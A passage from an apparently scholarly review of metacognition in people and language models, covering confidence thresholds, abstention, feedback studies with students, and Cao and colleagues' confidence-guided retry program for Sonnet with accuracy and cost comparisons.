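Moon also trained one model, OLMo 3 7B, to follow stated confidence thresholds. It did not consistently follow thresholds absent from its training, and it stopped abstaining when the prompt had one extra line. This suggests that it had learned to respond to particular prompts more than to compare its confidence with the threshold. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose, but still failed a test Moon had specified in advance.

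### Penalties and feedback in people

People adjust to a penalty without going to either extreme. Koriat and Goldsmith's students required more confidence before answering when errors were penalized more heavily, and their choices still followed their confidence. The best example of improving these decisions in people is the study by Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo, in which students scored better once they knew how many answers to mark as guesses.

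The experimenters did not tell the students which answers to mark, so the students had to judge for themselves which ones were doubtful. They judged well enough to raise their scores. Their original mistake was therefore that they withheld too many answers, and either a strict criterion or underconfidence could have caused this.

The fault was also small. The averages imply that about 53% of the answers they first marked as guesses were right, hardly better than a coin toss, so leaving them out lost them only 0.02 points per question. The feedback may have failed to help on later tests because the best number of guesses depends on how hard a test is, so knowing it for one test helps little on the next.

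Feedback can also improve monitoring. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that training or experience improves people's calibration, even in children as young as three. Higham and Goldsmith's dispute over the effects of feedback shows how hard it can be to tell better monitoring from better control. The difference is clearer in the Swiss schoolchildren, because practice with the task seems to have improved their decisions to keep or withdraw answers but not the accuracy of their confidence.

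### A rule that decides when to try again

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao and colleagues, May 2026) is the most direct attempt to give a language model the control it lacks. It first tested nine models on 100 problems in text, code and images. Before solving each problem, a model rated from 0 to 1 whether it felt it knew the answer, and was not allowed to calculate anything. After answering, it rated how certain it was. The paper calls this second rating a "judgment of learning", but it is ordinary retrospective confidence, because the model isn't studying anything for a later test.

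Both ratings usually predicted success. The AUROC of the second rating was 0.87 for GPT-OSS, 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.66 for Gemma 4. Calibration was much worse. In six of the nine models, at least one of the two ratings was off by more than 40 percentage points on average. Only Sonnet met all the paper's standards for resolution and calibration.

Cao and colleagues then compared each model's ratings with the length of its reasoning, and found no general tendency to reason for longer when confidence was low. They take this as a sign that the models monitor themselves but don't act on it. But the results varied by developer. Anthropic's models often reasoned for less time on problems they were confident about, while several open-weight models reasoned for longer on them. Longer reasoning is also not always the right response to doubt, because it is better to stop early on a hopeless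 problem.

For the main experiment, they built a program around Sonnet that worked as follows:

1. Sonnet rates its feeling of knowing, solves the problem and rates its confidence in the answer.
2. A rule fitted on the 100 problems turns the two ratings into an estimated chance of being right. If the estimate is high enough, the program accepts the answer.
3. Otherwise Sonnet tries again, up to four attempts in all. It sees its earlier answers and its reasons for doubting them, but not its earlier reasoning, and the prompt tells it to use a different method.
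4. A fresh copy of Sonnet reads all the attempts, without their ratings, and picks one.

The program raised accuracy on 1,859 new questions from 48.3% to 56.9%. The table compares it with other ways of using more computation on the same model.

| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Budget forcing: makes the model keep reasoning when it would stop | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
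| Self-Refine: the model criticises and revises its answer | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Four attempts, and a separate scoring model picks one | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, and a language model combines them | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Cao and colleagues' program | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The program did better than the two methods that always made four attempts, with little more than half the compute. It also beat budget forcing, the method closest to it in compute, by 5.4 points. But the program differs from each of these methods in several ways. It decides when to retry, passes on the reasons for doubt, asks for a new method and picks among the attempts in its own way. Only the decision about when to retry is control by confidence in the sense that matters here.

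A smaller test on 100 questions isolates the effect of the ratings. The program got 44.0% right with one attempt, 45.7% when it retried at random, and 47.0% when it used the ratings to decide when to retry. Random and guided retries used the same number of attempts on average. The difference between them is about one question in a hundred, far too small to show that the ratings helped. The large experiment did not include random retries, so the source of its 8.6-point gain is uncertain.

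When the program used the ratings to decide when to stop, 76.7% of the first answers it accepted were right, compared with 42.6% when it stopped at random. The study did not test abstention, because the program always gives an answer in the end. If it had said "I don't know" instead of trying again, it would have given fewer answers, but over three quarters of them would have been right.

The ratings were much less useful for choosing among attempts at the same problem. They varied more than five times as much between problems as between attempts at one problem, and picking the attempt with the highest rating did no better than making a single attempt. Sonnet's confidence therefore seems to reflect a problem's difficulty more than whether a particular solution contains a mistake.

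### From the repair back to the fault

The table sets out what each repair implies about the fault it was meant to correct.

| Repair | What changed | Where that puts the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a model the penalty, or never to abstain | The criterion | In control, as far as the change helped |
| Abstaining when two attempts disagree | The criterion, using a new signal | Unclear, as one attempt may not contain the signal |
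| Rewarding abstention in training | The criterion and the quality of the answers | Partly in control and partly in knowledge |
| Penalising errors heavily in training | The criterion only, far too much | Nowhere, as the repair created a new fault |
| Telling students how many answers to mark as guesses | The criterion | In the criterion or in underconfidence |
| Retrying when Sonnet's ratings are low | The use of the ratings, the feedback and the final choice | Possibly in control, but random retries did almost as well |

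The inference is safest when the repair does not change the model, as with an instruction or an outside rule. Even then, asking for a rating may produce a judgment the model would not otherwise have made. When Sonnet made a single attempt, it had no instruction to rate itself and no option to start again, so its failure to retry is weak evidence of poor control.

The effects of training are harder to interpret because training can change both the signal and how the model uses it. A model that abstains well after training may have learned to use an old signal or acquired a new one. Training can also change where the model's activations carry the information. Zhang and colleagues found that training for accuracy often weakened the models' own confidence signals, but that refitting a probe to the new activations recovered most of what had been lost. A tester who relied on the old measure would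 have concluded that monitoring had got worse.

One remedy is to compare the trained model's decisions with the best that an outside rule can do using signals from the original model. If the rule does as well, the original model had enough information and the fault was in control. But the result depends on which signal the rule uses. TruthRL's training improved monitoring when judged by the original models' output probabilities, because the share of withheld answers that were wrong rose from 59.5% to 84.3%. It improved only control when judged by semantic entropy, because the original models' repeated answers already supported an equally good choice.
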